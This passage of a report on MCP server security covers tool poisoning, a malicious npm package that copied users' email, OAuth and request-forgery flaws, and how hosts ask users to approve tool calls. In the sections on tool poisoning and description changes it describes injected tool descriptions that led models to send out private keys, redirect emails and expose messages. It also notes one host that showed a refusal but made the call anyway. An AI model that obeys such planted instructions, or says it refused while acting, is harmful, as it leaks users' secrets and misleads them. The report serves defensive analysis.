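Approved lists usually identify a server by its name, but a name can disappear from a registry and later return, possibly under a new owner. Bharti recorded 778 such returns to the official registry over three months. The entry had changed in 43 of these cases and the description in 12. Brief technical outages are a likelier explanation than new owners, because most entries came back identical and a new owner would have needed control of the same GitHub account or domain. But Bharti's data don't show who owned each name before and after.

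### Tool poisoning

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs published a notice about tool poisoning. Kraishan credits this notice, among other reports, with first drawing attention to the problem. The attack works because the model reads the tool descriptions, while the user often sees only the server's name and approves the server on that basis. The server's code may be harmless, so a reviewer who inspects only the code can miss the attack.

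Li and Gao reproduced the effect with a tool that adds two numbers. Its description included an instruction to fetch a private key from the user's computer and pass it along with the numbers. When the user asked for a sum, the model sent the key to whoever controlled the server. They tested such descriptions in four popular hosts with up to three models, five times for each combination. When the description was written to misuse the host's built-in tools, such as its file reader, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time. GPT-4o complied in 20% to 80% of runs, depending on the host. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes flagged the instruction as abnormal but still followed it. All three models date from 2025, and newer ones may well resist better.

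A poisoned tool can do harm without being called, because the model reads all the tool descriptions together and text from one server can change how it uses another. In Li and Gao's demonstration, a description on a malicious server changed the recipient of an email that the user sent through a legitimate one. Three of the four hosts showed only a short summary by default, so the user would have seen that the email was sent but not to whom. An operator that admits one bad server therefore risks compromising every server already in the same host.

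Of the four hosts, only Claude Desktop sometimes blocked these calls. In some cases it displayed a refusal but made the call anyway.

### What scans of server code have found

*Model Context Protocol (MCP) at First Glance* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) scanned 1,899 open-source servers with a general code scanner and one built for MCP. It found general vulnerabilities in 7.2% of the servers and tool poisoning in 5.5%. Later studies of larger collections found far less poisoning.

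| Study | Servers examined | Tool poisoning | Other security flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | 1,899 open-source servers, March 2025 | 5.5% | 7.2% with general vulnerabilities |
| Li and Gao | Servers from four registries of links, mid-2025 | 18 servers with suspicious descriptions | 833 servers with exploitable vulnerabilities |
| Kraishan | 14,353 servers in the official registry with public code, August 2026 | None | About 7.6% with a serious flaw, after correction for false alarms |

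If 5.5% of the servers in Kraishan's study had poisoned tools, nearly 800 servers would be affected. The studies cover different servers, and attackers or registries may have changed their practices between 2025 and 2026, but differences between the scanners probably explain much of the gap. Scanners built for MCP have produced many false alarms in other tests, which would make the 5.5% too high. Kraishan's scanner looks for known patterns of wording and would miss a disguised instruction, which would make its count too low.

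Kraishan's finding of zero poisoning cases also covers fewer servers than it seems to, because the scanner could check for poisoning only where it extracted tool definitions from the code, which it did in 4,238 of 13,051 repositories. Kraishan calculates with 95% confidence that the true rate of detectable poisoning is below 0.027%, but this treats all 14,353 servers as checked. The same calculation for 4,238 repositories gives an upper limit of about 0.09%. That is still very low, so crude poisoning seems to be rare in the official registry, but nobody knows how common disguised poisoning is.

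The more ordinary flaws are easier to count, but a person still needs to confirm them. Kraishan checked 294 of the scanner's findings by hand and judged 56% of them real. Accuracy varied greatly by type. The scanner was right in 93% of its warnings that a server didn't fix the versions of the software it relies on, but in only 17% of its warnings that an outsider could inject commands. Most of the serious flaws that remained after correction were servers open to the network with weak or no access control.

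In the study by Oliveira and Fiser, an AI agent flagged 17,558 vulnerabilities in its first pass. A second agent removed the obvious errors, and a different model then cut a random sample of 2,287 down to 438, which people still had to read. An operator with a few dozen servers has far fewer findings to check, but also fewer people to check them.

Reviewing tools one at a time also misses dangerous combinations, which can arise even within a single server. Zha and colleagues describe a server with one tool that blocks dangerous commands and another that writes files. The second can be used to get around the first, although each works as intended. A reviewer therefore has to consider each new tool together with those the operator has already approved.

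### The postmark-mcp package

The best-known malicious MCP server passed as an official one and turned harmful after an update. Postmark, which delivers email for other businesses, had published an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. On 15 September 2025 a developer uploaded a copy to npm under the name postmark-mcp, according to The Hacker News (2025). The first fifteen versions worked properly. Version 1.0.16, released on 17 September, added a line of code that secretly copied every email to an address the developer controlled.

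Koi noticed the change and contacted the developer, who didn't answer but deleted the package from npm. The deletion prevented new installations, but copies already on people's computers would keep forwarding mail until someone removed them. Postmark told users to uninstall the package, check their email logs and consider replacing any credentials they had sent by email.

Oversight first failed at admission. The package carried Postmark's name, but Postmark's documentation did not list it. Postmark now tells customers to avoid anything that claims to be from the company but isn't listed there. Checking the developer's background would probably not have helped. Koi describes him as a software engineer who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

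Oversight failed again when the server was updated. Li and Gao explain that a common way to start a local server fetches the newest version from npm each time. Anyone with that setup therefore received version 1.0.16 without deciding to install it. The update changed only the code, so the tool would have looked and behaved the same to the user and the model.

The size of the theft is uncertain. Koi says a tool can be legitimate "for months" before turning malicious, and puts downloads at 1,500 a week. The Hacker News dates the malicious version only two days after the first upload and reports 1,643 downloads in all. The download figures are compatible if the package was available for little more than a week. Koi's estimate of 300 affected organisations is a guess that assumes one in five downloads represented an organisation using the package. Fifteen releases can look like a long record,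 but these took two days, so a version number is weak evidence of a package's history.

### How often servers change under the same name

A server can change after it is approved at installation. An automatic update can replace a local server's code, and a remote server's owner can change any part of it. Hosts also fetch tool descriptions again, for example when they restart, and Li and Gao found that the hosts they tested did not check the new text. In another Invariant Labs demonstration from 2025, which the NSA describes, a malicious server offered a harmless description at installation and switched to a harmful one after its second use. It then caused the client to expose the user's WhatsApp messages from a separate, trusted server.

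Kraishan measured how common such changes are, but only in registry entries. The census covered all 21,643 servers in the official registry in August 2026, with version records going back to September 2025. Kraishan compared each version with the next for the 8,900 servers that had published more than one.

| Change between versions | Share of the 8,900 servers |
|---|---|
| Any change to the description, packages or remote address | 51.1% |
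| A silent change, in which the identifiers stayed the same but the meaning or destination changed | 40.6% |
| A remote address moved to a different host machine or domain | 4.2% (370 servers) |

These percentages exclude the 12,743 servers with a single version. Across the whole registry, about 21% of servers changed in some way and 1.7% moved their remote address elsewhere. The silent changes are also less alarming than they sound. Kraishan counts every reworded description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with silent changes had a reworded description. Since a registry description has at most 100 characters, many of these edits may be corrections or new slogans.

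The 370 servers that moved are a greater concern, because an agent could start sending data to a different machine under the same server name. Kraishan thinks most were routine moves to a new hosting service. But neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover, and the protocol doesn't notify users of either.

Servers with silent changes had about three times the odds of a serious flaw in their code. Kraishan suggests that careless development leads to both, so the changes themselves may not cause the flaws. If so, frequent unexplained changes are an easily checked warning sign for a reviewer who can't inspect the code.

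Bharti tracked the same registry more closely, taking 120 snapshots between 30 April and 28 July 2026, as it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. Three-quarters of the servers' entries never changed in that time. This is consistent with Kraishan's census, which found no change in about four-fifths of servers, although the two studies compared slightly different fields.

On a typical day about 1.5% of entries changed, but Bharti found that only 11.9% had changed after 30 days, because the same servers changed repeatedly. The 5% of servers that changed most often produced 61% of all changes. If each day's changes had fallen on a random set of servers, the 30-day share would have been 1 − (1 − 0.01465)³⁰, or about 36%. An operator who set a review schedule from the daily rate would therefore greatly overestimate how quickly most approvals go out of date. New servers change the most. Among servers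 Bharti could follow from the start, the rate fell from about 20 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week to 7 in the tenth.

Neither study observed the tools themselves. A server can change every tool description it gives the model without changing its registry entry, and it would still count among the stable majority. No one has yet measured how often tool descriptions change across the registry.

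### Fixed versions, comparisons and renewed reviews

The simplest published remedy is to pin the version, which means the operator records the exact release it approved and installs nothing else until someone reviews the next one. Kraishan recommends also storing the address of any remote server and a fingerprint of the package, a short code computed from its contents, so that the host can warn the user if either changes. Pinning would have protected anyone who had pinned an earlier version of postmark-mcp, but not someone who first installed it after 17 September and pinned the malicious version.

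Fixing versions also delays security repairs. The NSA wants operators to follow announcements of new flaws and install the fixes promptly, so somebody has to watch for new releases and approve them one by one. Kraishan found that roughly 3% of servers don't fix the versions of the other software they rely on, so new code can arrive even when the server's own version stays the same. Fixing versions does little for remote servers, whose owners can change the program without changing its address.

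Comparing tool descriptions works for both local and remote servers. Microsoft says its clients save the descriptions at approval, compare them on each connection and block the call if they differ. This would catch a switch like the one in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration if the client compares the descriptions every time it fetches them, not only when it connects. But harmless changes also cause interruptions, since a corrected spelling mistake triggers the same alarm as a hidden instruction. Without data on how often tool descriptions change, an operator can't predict how many alarms there will be. If the host passes the decision to the user, that person has more approvals to consider.

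Checking tool descriptions wouldn't have caught postmark-mcp, where only the code changed. It also misses harmful text in a tool's results. Li and Gao found that fake error messages misled models more often than poisoned descriptions did, and that the hosts did not show users the fake errors.

The third remedy is to review servers again, either on a schedule or when something changes. Bharti calculated the work for an automated scanner that covers the whole official registry. Checking only the descriptions that have changed takes about 39 checks a day, while rechecking everything takes about 2,700 a day on a weekly cycle or 630 on a monthly one. An operator with 40 approved servers would have only 40 reviews a month, but each would take a person much longer than a scanner takes to read 100 characters. A monthly cycle could also leave a malicious update in place for weeks.

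Bharti tested whether reviewers could save work by rechecking only the servers that had changed most often before. Rechecking the top 5% caught only about 20% of the already listed servers whose descriptions later changed. Most of the servers that changed had not changed before. Bharti recommends rechecking a description as soon as it changes and also rechecking the full list regularly.

A review done promptly can still be out of date if it uses an old copy of the registry. When Bharti examined his own scanner's results, 747 of 18,543 verdicts referred to descriptions that were no longer in the registry. About half of those were already wrong when issued, because the scanner had been reading a delayed copy. It no longer issues verdicts on copies more than 24 hours old.

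Kraishan argues that the registry should do some of this work. It could store tool definitions with each version, publish a machine-readable list of differences for hosts, and treat a move to a new remote address as a major change that needs fresh consent. Operators would then not have to collect and compare everything themselves. But a server can still give a host different definitions from those it filed with the registry, so a client would have to compare the two when it connects.

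## Setting identities and permissions

A server that passes review still needs limits on who may use it and what it may do. Each time the bookkeeping firm's agent changes the product's code, the firm should be able to answer four questions.

| Question | What determines the answer | In the bookkeeping firm |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling? | How the client identifies itself | The desktop application, or a program imitating it |
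| On whose behalf? | Who signed in | One particular support employee |
| What does the token permit? | Its scopes, and the server it is for | Reading tickets, or editing one repository |
| What can the server itself reach? | Its own credentials, its place in the network and its access to the computer | Source code, and any other file the employee can open |

Strict controls on employees can hide loose controls on a server. Suppose the firm ran one repository server for all staff, with a token for all of the firm's code. Each employee might sign in properly with narrow permissions, but the server would carry out their requests with its own, much wider ones. Research by Huang and colleagues, cited by Zhou and colleagues, found that servers commonly have a related fault. They store the authorization from one call and reuse it for later calls, whoever makes them.

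MCP also involves more parties than an ordinary website login. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) lists the user, the host, the clients and the servers, and notes that authorization may cross from one organisation into another. The bookkeeping firm depends on a host vendor, a ticketing company and an outside developer, so it controls only part of the chain.

### How the authorization rules developed

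| Version | What the maintainers added |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | No login rules |
| March 2025 | Rules based on OAuth; automatic registration of clients |
| June 2025 | Separate login services; tokens for one named server |
| November 2025 | Permission requests in steps; published identity documents for clients |
| July 2026 | A check on who issued a reply; client credentials tied to their issuer |

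Under the current rules, the desktop application's first request to the ticket server fails because it carries no token. The server's refusal points the application to the authorization server, which signs people in and issues access tokens. The application identifies itself there and opens the employee's browser at the sign-in page. If the employee agrees, the authorization server sends back a short-lived code, which the application exchanges for a token. The application must also present a proof key, a one-time secret it created at the start, so a thief who has only the code can't use it.

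The June 2025 changes dealt with servers that might misuse a token. A client now has to name the server it wants a token for, and that server must reject tokens meant for any other server and must not pass the client's token on to another service. If these rules are followed, a dishonest ticket server can't use the token it receives on a remote repository server.

A November 2025 revision to the rules lets a client start with few permissions and ask for more when a task needs them. The rules previously had no standard procedure for adding a permission during a task.

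Authorization was optional in the March 2025 rules and remains so in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the chapter now in force. The maintainers "strongly recommend" it for servers that handle a user's own data, and where an operator needs to know who did what. The authorization rules cover only remote servers. A local server takes its credentials from the settings of the computer it runs on, so the sign-in procedure and its checks don't apply to it.

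Older servers lag behind the rules for several reasons. In January 2026, Stack Overflow (2026) described the June 2025 version as more widely implemented than the November one, which was then about two months old. When the July 2026 version came out, Anthropic was still adding support for it to its own products. Server authors have little immediate reason to hurry, because retired features stay in the specification for at least a year. Zhou and colleagues suspect, based on the flaws they found, that many developers built only enough of the login procedure for clients to connect and left out the security checks.

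### Checking who issued a credential

A host with ten remote servers may deal with ten authorization servers. This allows a mix-up attack, in which a malicious authorization server gets the client to send it a code that a legitimate one issued. According to the maintainers' announcement on the Model Context Protocol (MCP) blog, such attacks are more prevalent in MCP because one client typically connects to many servers.

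Since July 2026, a client has had to record which authorization server it is using before opening the browser. The authorization server should include its name, called the issuer, in its reply. Before sending the authorization code anywhere, the client compares the two names character by character and discards the reply if they differ.

This protection is limited because naming the issuer is still only a recommendation for authorization servers. If a reply doesn't name the issuer, and the authorization server never announced that it would, the client proceeds without this check. The maintainers expect to require the name in a later version.

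Besides the user's token, a client application may have its own credentials, an ID and a secret that prove which application it is. It must now store these under the name of the authorization server that issued them and never send them to a different one. If the ticketing company changed its login service, the desktop application would have to register again. If someone had entered the application's credentials by hand, it should show an error instead of trying them on the new service.

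The maintainers also retired automatic registration, the most common way for clients to register. They had strongly recommended it in March 2025 because no client can know every server in advance, but it lets anyone register under any name. The maintainers explained on the Model Context Protocol blog that an administrator may also see hundreds or thousands of records for one application, because each installation usually gets its own ID.

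The replacement, first recommended in November 2025, is a short document that the application's vendor publishes on its own website. Its web address serves as the client's ID, and it lists the addresses to which an authorization server may send codes. A stranger can't change that list without controlling the vendor's website. This identifies the calling application more reliably, but not completely. Desktop applications receive their codes on the user's own computer, where Zhou and colleagues warn that another program can impersonate them.

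### Central control by employers

Under the standard rules, each employee authorizes each server separately. As a result, the security team can't apply a single policy, and an employee can connect a personal account to a work tool. When someone leaves, the employer has to cancel their access one service at a time.

The Enterprise-Managed Authorization extension moves the authorization decision to the employer's identity provider, the service that manages staff accounts and sign-ins. Auth0's *Model Context Protocol Nov 2025 Specification Update* (2026) describes this shift from individual to organisation as part of the November 2025 update. The maintainers declared the extension stable in mid-2026. InfoQ (2026) reports that the aim is a "zero-touch" process in which users sign in once and reach every approved server without further setup.

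An administrator decides which groups of staff may use which servers. When an employee signs in, the identity provider gives the client a verifiable statement of who the employee is. The client exchanges that statement for an access token at the server's own authorization server, without showing the employee a consent page.

Departing staff should also lose access sooner. According to Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, renewing a token no longer interrupts anyone, so administrators can make tokens expire quickly. Anthropic offered the feature as a beta to business customers. At launch, Okta was the only identity provider, and seven server vendors supported the feature, including Asana, Atlassian and Figma. If the bookkeeping firm's ticketing company doesn't support the extension, each employee still has to authorize that server individually.

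*Enterprise-Managed Authorization Shows MCP Is Growing Up*, from the software vendor Obot AI, stresses that the extension determines whether a user may reach a server. The extension doesn't check whether a particular call is sensible. Without the consent page, employees also lose a chance to notice an excessive permission, and one generous group setting applies to everyone in the group.

### The May 2026 study of remote servers

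Zhou and colleagues tested how well servers implement OAuth. Of the 2,428 servers they had found with OAuth, 1,118 let clients register themselves, which the researchers needed to run their tests without arranging access to each server by hand. They then removed duplicates, servers that turned out to need no login, and servers they couldn't test, which left 119.

The researchers connected to these servers with an ordinary client, Copilot in the editor Visual Studio Code, and recorded the traffic. Their software pieced together each full sign-in and looked for missing protections. It also sent altered requests to see if the server accepted them. The software raised 379 alerts, and the researchers confirmed 325 by hand. They used their own accounts and did not take over anyone else's.

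All 119 servers had at least one confirmed flaw.

| Flaw | Servers affected, of 119 |
|---|---|
| Anyone could register a client with any return address | 114 (95.8%) |
| The server accepted a missing or weakened proof key | 81 (68.1%) |
| The consent page didn't show where the code would go | 72 (60.5%) |
| The server accepted a return address other than the registered one | 28 (23.5%) |
| The server accepted a client ID that nobody had registered | 12 (10.1%) |
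| The same code worked more than once | 6 (5.0%) |

After the user agrees, the authorization server sends a code to the return address. If a stranger can register any return address, the code may go to the stranger. The user still has to follow a misleading link and approve the request, but the sign-in page is real. Nine flaws from the study received numbers in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, and seven of them were of this type.

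These percentages come from 119 servers, about 5% of those that used OAuth, and don't describe remote servers in general. Every server in the sample allowed self-registration, but only 46% of all OAuth servers advertised it, so the sample was bound to show a high rate of registration flaws. The team also excluded 316 servers because strict company access controls kept it out, and those servers may well be better protected.

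Ordinary OAuth services also have flawed logins. Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Philippaerts and colleagues in which 97 of 100 such services left at least one known threat unaddressed. Of the services that supported proof keys, 43% could be made to accept logins without them. The MCP figure of 68% is higher, but the two teams tested different kinds of services with different tools.

The table shows that the most effective small change is for authorization servers to reject any request without a proper proof key, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. This alone would remove the flaw in 81 of the servers. For registration, the paper recommends a list of permitted return addresses and a move to the published identity documents.

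### A server without a login

The open customer database that Zhou and colleagues found was an internal service, and its operator had left out the login by mistake. The researchers reported the flaw to the company, and the flaw received a CVE number, but their paper does not mention a fix.

Requiring a login would have prevented this. The company could also have prevented it by keeping the server off the public internet, since only its own staff needed it. Keeping a server private is harder with cloud-hosted AI applications, because they usually have to reach it from outside the company. Anthropic's MCP tunnels, a preview feature, connect Claude to a server inside a private network without giving the server a public address.

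### A session number accepted as identity

Grafana is a widely used program that collects measurements and logs from a company's systems and shows them on dashboards. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) describes two weaknesses that the company Pillar Security found in Grafana's MCP server. One was in how the server handled session numbers, which older versions of MCP used to link a series of requests.

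SC Media reported that the server checked whether a session number had the right format, but not whether the caller had a valid credential. A caller who had never logged in could therefore make up a number and use the server's tools. The protocol made this mistake possible because it didn't define how to connect a session to an identity, as the NSA noted in May 2026.

The other weakness let a caller choose where the server sent its requests. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026), published on 11 August, rates its severity 9.1 out of 10. That score assumes a caller who already has some access, but a caller could get that access with a made-up session number. Together, the two weaknesses could have let a stranger read data from inside a company's network. Grafana Labs blocked requests to other addresses in version 1.1.0.

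A month earlier, Grafana Labs had fixed a similar flaw that let an outsider obtain the server's own access token. Anyone with that token could act with the server's permissions, regardless of the limits the operator had set for each user.

The July 2026 version of MCP has no sessions, so a server that follows it can't repeat this exact error. But a developer would recreate the problem by treating the identifiers that replaced sessions as proof of who is calling.

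### Access to every repository

Users gave GitHub's MCP server blanket access, even though the agent may have needed only one repository for many tasks. The NSA, citing a 2025 report by Invariant Labs, writes that malicious or compromised tools could use this access to read private repositories and publish their contents in public ones without the user's knowledge.

This happened without anyone breaking a login, because the token was genuine and covered both reading and publishing. The NSA doesn't describe a fix by GitHub, and a patch to the server could only partly fix the problem while the token stayed so broad. The agency found that permissions for specific repositories or operations were missing. If the token had covered only a single private repository, the agent could not have reached other private code or published it in a public repository.

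### Requests to internal addresses

Many servers fetch web pages or data from an address that the agent supplies. These servers often run inside a company's network, where they can reach systems that outsiders can't. If a server doesn't check the address, anyone who can influence the agent can reach those systems through the server. Security engineers call this server-side request forgery, and the second Grafana weakness was an example.

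Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* that by October 2026 five organisations had fixed flaws of this kind in their MCP servers after one independent researcher, Syed Anas Mohiuddin, reported them. The five were Google, JPMorgan Chase, the database company Weaviate, the French government's digital directorate and the Indonesian city of Tangerang.

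Google's server for connecting agents to databases didn't check the numerical address behind a request or strictly limit redirects, which send a request to another address. Google added lists of allowed and blocked addresses and a guard against domain names that switch to a different address after the check. Weaviate restricted the relevant settings to Google's own services.

JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched content. One checked each address against an approved list, while the other fetched content from any address it received. The bank had adapted the server from an Amazon project that, according to Mohiuddin, never fetched content from an address supplied by a caller. An operator who relied on a review of the original project would have missed the flaw.

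Mohiuddin had argued in May that the problem was structural and predicted that teams that shared no code would all produce it. The five cases fit that prediction, but he found them himself, and five examples don't show what share of servers have the flaw. He also reported that five US federal servers, one of them for veterans' benefit claims, still had unresolved findings in October.

An operator can limit the damage from a flawed server without waiting for a developer to fix it. The NSA recommends sending outgoing traffic through a filter that permits only specific addresses, and denying a server access to internal networks it doesn't need. A flawed tool would still attempt requests outside those limits, but the network would block them.

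### Credentials sent to the wrong party

In September 2026 the maintainers fixed a flaw in the official Python library for building clients and servers. A client asks each new server where to log in, and the library did not always check the answer. According to The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), a malicious server could direct the client to a login service the attacker controlled, and the client would then send that service its secret, the user's authorization code and the proof key.

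An attacker with all three could obtain a valid token from the real login service. The security company Cycode, which reported the flaw, demonstrated the complete exchange in a test. When a person had to approve the sign-in, the page was genuine and showed no sign of a problem. Programs that log in on their own needed no approval.

The July rules on issuers should prevent this kind of error. But as the maintainers acknowledge in the rules, comparing names in the reply is not enough if the client got the expected name from the attacker. The repaired library works out which login service to expect before it fetches any details, and it rejects details that name a different one. These checks arrived in versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 on 7 September, about six weeks after the maintainers published the rules.

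Installing the new version was not always enough. For two login methods that run without a person, the maintainers warned that "upgrading changes nothing" until the developer also specifies which login service the credentials belong to. Version 1.30.0 produces a warning about this, but Python hides that type of warning by default. Developers also had to clear old registrations once, because those weren't tied to any login service. Anyone whose client might have connected to an untrusted server needed to replace the client's secret and cancel its tokens.

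An operator running someone else's application can't make most of these changes, but it can ask the host vendor which version of the library the product uses and whether the vendor has set the expected login service. Until the vendor answers, the operator's only protection is to limit connections to trusted servers.

### Least privilege in the bookkeeping firm

Least privilege means that each program gets only the permissions its task requires. The maintainers recommend it for scopes, and the NSA extends it to files and networks. At the bookkeeping firm, the task is to read a customer's ticket, find the fault and correct the code.

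| Resource | What the task needs | What blanket access would add | What the firm loses by narrowing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets | Read tickets | Reply to customers; change or delete tickets | The employee has to answer the customer and close the ticket |
| Code | Read and edit the product's repository | Read and edit every repository, public or private | The agent can't follow a fault into another repository |
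| Employee's computer | The folder with the product's code | Every file the employee can open | The employee has to copy in any logs or notes kept elsewhere |
| Network | The service that stores the code | Internal systems and any website | The repository server can't fetch documentation or software from elsewhere |
| Time | A token that expires soon | A token that works until someone cancels it | More frequent renewals |

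A narrow ticket permission also removes the agent's simplest way of sending information out, because the agent can no longer write to customers. The code permission matters for the same reason, since a blanket token would let the agent copy private code into a public repository if the firm kept one for sample code.

The firm can use the step-by-step procedure for the ticket server, which is remote. The agent starts with permission to read. If an employee later asks it to add a note to a ticket, the server rejects the request and names the permission required. The client then requests a new token, and the employee approves the added permission. Each such request interrupts the employee, so the maintainers advise that servers list all the permissions an operation requires at once.

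Permissions gained this way tend to accumulate. When a client asks for a new token, it should include the permissions it requested before, or it might lose the ability to do earlier work. After a few weeks of varied tasks, an employee's token could be almost as broad as the blanket token the firm wanted to avoid. Short-lived tokens don't necessarily solve this, because a client can often renew one without asking the user again.

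The repository server runs on the employee's computer, outside MCP's authorization rules. The firm therefore has to set up the token in advance at the service that stores the code, then put it in the computer's settings. A read-only token would be safer for employees who investigate faults but don't fix them. Employees who fix faults need a token that also allows editing, but the agent then has permission to edit even while it is only searching. An identity provider doesn't centrally control this token either, so the firm has to cancel it separately when an employee leaves.

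The token limits what the repository server can do to the stored code, but not what it can do on the computer. To limit that too, the NSA recommends using the isolation features built into operating systems, which can restrict a program to certain folders and connections. Setting them up takes some skill, and a mistake can stop the server from working.

None of these limits removes the confused deputy problem, because the agent still needs permission to edit the product's code.

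## Asking the user to approve an action

Unlike a token, the employee may be able to tell an edit they want from one that a stranger slipped into a ticket, if the host shows the edit before it happens and the employee reads it.

### What the specification asks for

Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025) states that hosts must obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, and the overview drafted for the July 2026 version keeps this rule unchanged. The overview explains that words such as MUST carry their formal meaning only in capitals. The "must" in the consent rule is in lower case, so a host vendor could skip asking the user without breaking a formal requirement. The chapter on tools does use capitals, but it says only that there SHOULD be a person who can deny calls.

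The Model Context Protocol's maintainers still acknowledge that it can't enforce consent, and they leave the design of approval requests to host vendors. The specification's tools chapter recommends that hosts ask users to confirm sensitive operations and show them a tool call's inputs before sending it, so that users can catch private data. It doesn't specify how often to ask or what the request should look like.

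The July version also lets servers display their own interactive pages inside a host. According to a post on the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026), actions started on these pages go through the same consent path as direct tool calls, so clicking a button there should not bypass approval.

### Five forms of approval

| Form | What the user sees | What can slip through | Interruptions |
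|---|---|---|---|
| Once per connection | The server's name, and perhaps a list of its tools | Every later call, and any change to the server | One per server |
| Once per tool | The tool's name and the inputs of the first call | Later calls with different inputs | One per tool |
| Every call | The inputs of each call, as far as they fit in the window | Anything a tired user no longer reads | One per call |
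| Risky calls only | The inputs of calls that the host classes as risky | Harmful calls that the host classes as safe | One per risky call |
| Automated reviewer | Usually nothing, unless the reviewer keeps blocking the agent | Calls that the reviewer misjudges | Very few |

Clients commonly ask the user for approval only once per connection. In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol wrote on its blog that most clients treat installation as the sign of trust and make no further distinctions. The user has no say if the server changes after approval.

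When a user approves each tool only once, that approval can cover far more than they had in mind. An employee who approves an editing tool to fix a typo on a help page has also approved it for changing the code that calculates invoices. Approval covers even more when the tool runs programs. For example, a rule that always allows the programming language Python allows almost any command in practice.

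Some hosts let users write standing rules before the agent starts. In an experiment described in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants supervised 18 actions by a simulated assistant over one imaginary day. Some answered a prompt for every action, some relied on an automated reviewer, and the rest first wrote rules that the assistant either followed or used to decide when to ask. Writing rules takes some effort at the start, and the rules can't cover situations the user didn't foresee.

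### Approval in open-source hosts

Majeed and colleagues found an approval step in 638 (37%) of the 1,714 open-source hosts they could classify on this point. They counted a host only if its code clearly stopped a tool call until the user answered. One such host, ChatMCP, opens a window that the user can't close without allowing or cancelling the call. Another, 5ire, offers three answers: always, never or only this time. NextChat, by contrast, sends the model's request straight to the tool and just records it.

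The most common arrangement, found in 40% of hosts, was a log and an on/off list of servers or tools, with no approval step. About 32% had all three controls. Another 20% had neither a list nor an approval step, so a poisoned tool description could trigger a call that the user had no chance to stop. Most of these hosts did keep a log.

The 37% may be too low for the applications that people use directly. Nearly a third of the sample was testing tools for developers and background software for managing servers, some of which may have no user to ask. A language model also did most of the sorting, based on about 20 files per host, so it could have missed an approval step in other files. But code can't show how many people leave the approval step on.

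### What the approval window shows

*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a November 2025 comparison of seven hosts. It rates how much of a call's inputs the user could see and whether the host warned about risky operations.

| Host | Visibility of inputs | Warnings about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cline | High | Yes |
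| Claude Desktop | Partial | Yes |
| Continue | Partial | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | Partial | Partial |
| Claude Code | Partial | Partial |
| Langflow | Low | Partial |
| Cursor | Low | No |

The rating for Cline seems generous. "High" should mean that the host displays all values prominently, but Huang and colleagues write elsewhere that both Cline and Claude Desktop make the user scroll sideways to read a long value. Someone who doesn't scroll may approve a call after seeing only its harmless beginning. These versions are a year old, and the vendors may have improved them.

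Showing every input still doesn't guarantee that the user understands the call. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) identifies uninformative prompts as a factor in 31 of 290 reports about agents and files. The prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A request to run a short setup script looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains. At the bookkeeping firm, a support employee who can't read code would learn little from a window showing every changed line.

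### Read-only labels

To ask the user only about risky calls, a host has to know which calls are risky. The easiest source is the server's own labels, such as "read-only" or "destructive", but these are only claims by the server's author. The specification requires clients to treat the labels as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it can't trust. The maintainers compromised by calling every label a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it. The problem is greatest for the "read-only" label, because clients mainly use it to skip a confirmation that a dishonest author would want to avoid.

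Labels are more useful where the operator already trusts the server. The bookkeeping firm could reasonably let `get_ticket` run without a prompt if the ticketing company labels it read-only. But the ticket's text could still mislead the model. The maintainers have discussed having the host mark the session as tainted once the agent has read outside text, and require approval for any later call that could send data out. This needs labels that MCP doesn't yet have. Five proposals for new labels were open in March, and the MCP working group still lists how labels relate to human approval as an open question.

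As of March, no MCP client displayed the existing labels when asking users for approval, according to the maintainers. The closest feature in wide use was the read-only mode of GitHub's server, which about 17% of its users had turned on.

### Confirmation requests from the server

A server can also request confirmation, which is useful when only the server has the information about what a call will cost or destroy. In the Model Context Protocol release announcement, the head of product at Supabase, a database hosting company, said it plans to have its tools confirm the price of a new project before creating it and check with the user before running a query that would delete data.

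Under the July 2026 rules, the server returns its question for the user as the call's result, along with a value for the client to send back, and closes the exchange. The client then repeats the call with the user's answer and that value. The Agentic AI Foundation explains that servers previously usually kept the call open while the user decided. In the foundation's demonstration, the server signs the value so that it can detect tampering.

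These requests protect users against mistakes by an honest server's tools, but a malicious server wouldn't send them. An honest server also can't confirm that a person replied, because the client sends back only the word "accept".

### How often users accept

Anthropic has published the clearest acceptance rates, for its programming agent Claude Code. Users accepted 93% of permission prompts according to *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97% according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Many of these prompts concern commands on the user's own computer, so the rate for calls to MCP servers alone could differ.

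Neither figure shows whether people read the prompts. If an agent asks to take only sensible actions, a careful user and one who never reads the prompts will both approve nearly all of them. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, cautions that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep work moving rather than growing trust.

Anthropic leans towards inattention as the explanation, noting that users of the same product reject 39% of the plans it presents. The comparison is suggestive, but people often reject a plan because they prefer another approach, not because they think it is dangerous. Users' settings are stronger evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks turned off, and 62% of users have at some point turned them off or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The acceptance rates leave out everyone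 who no longer sees a prompt.

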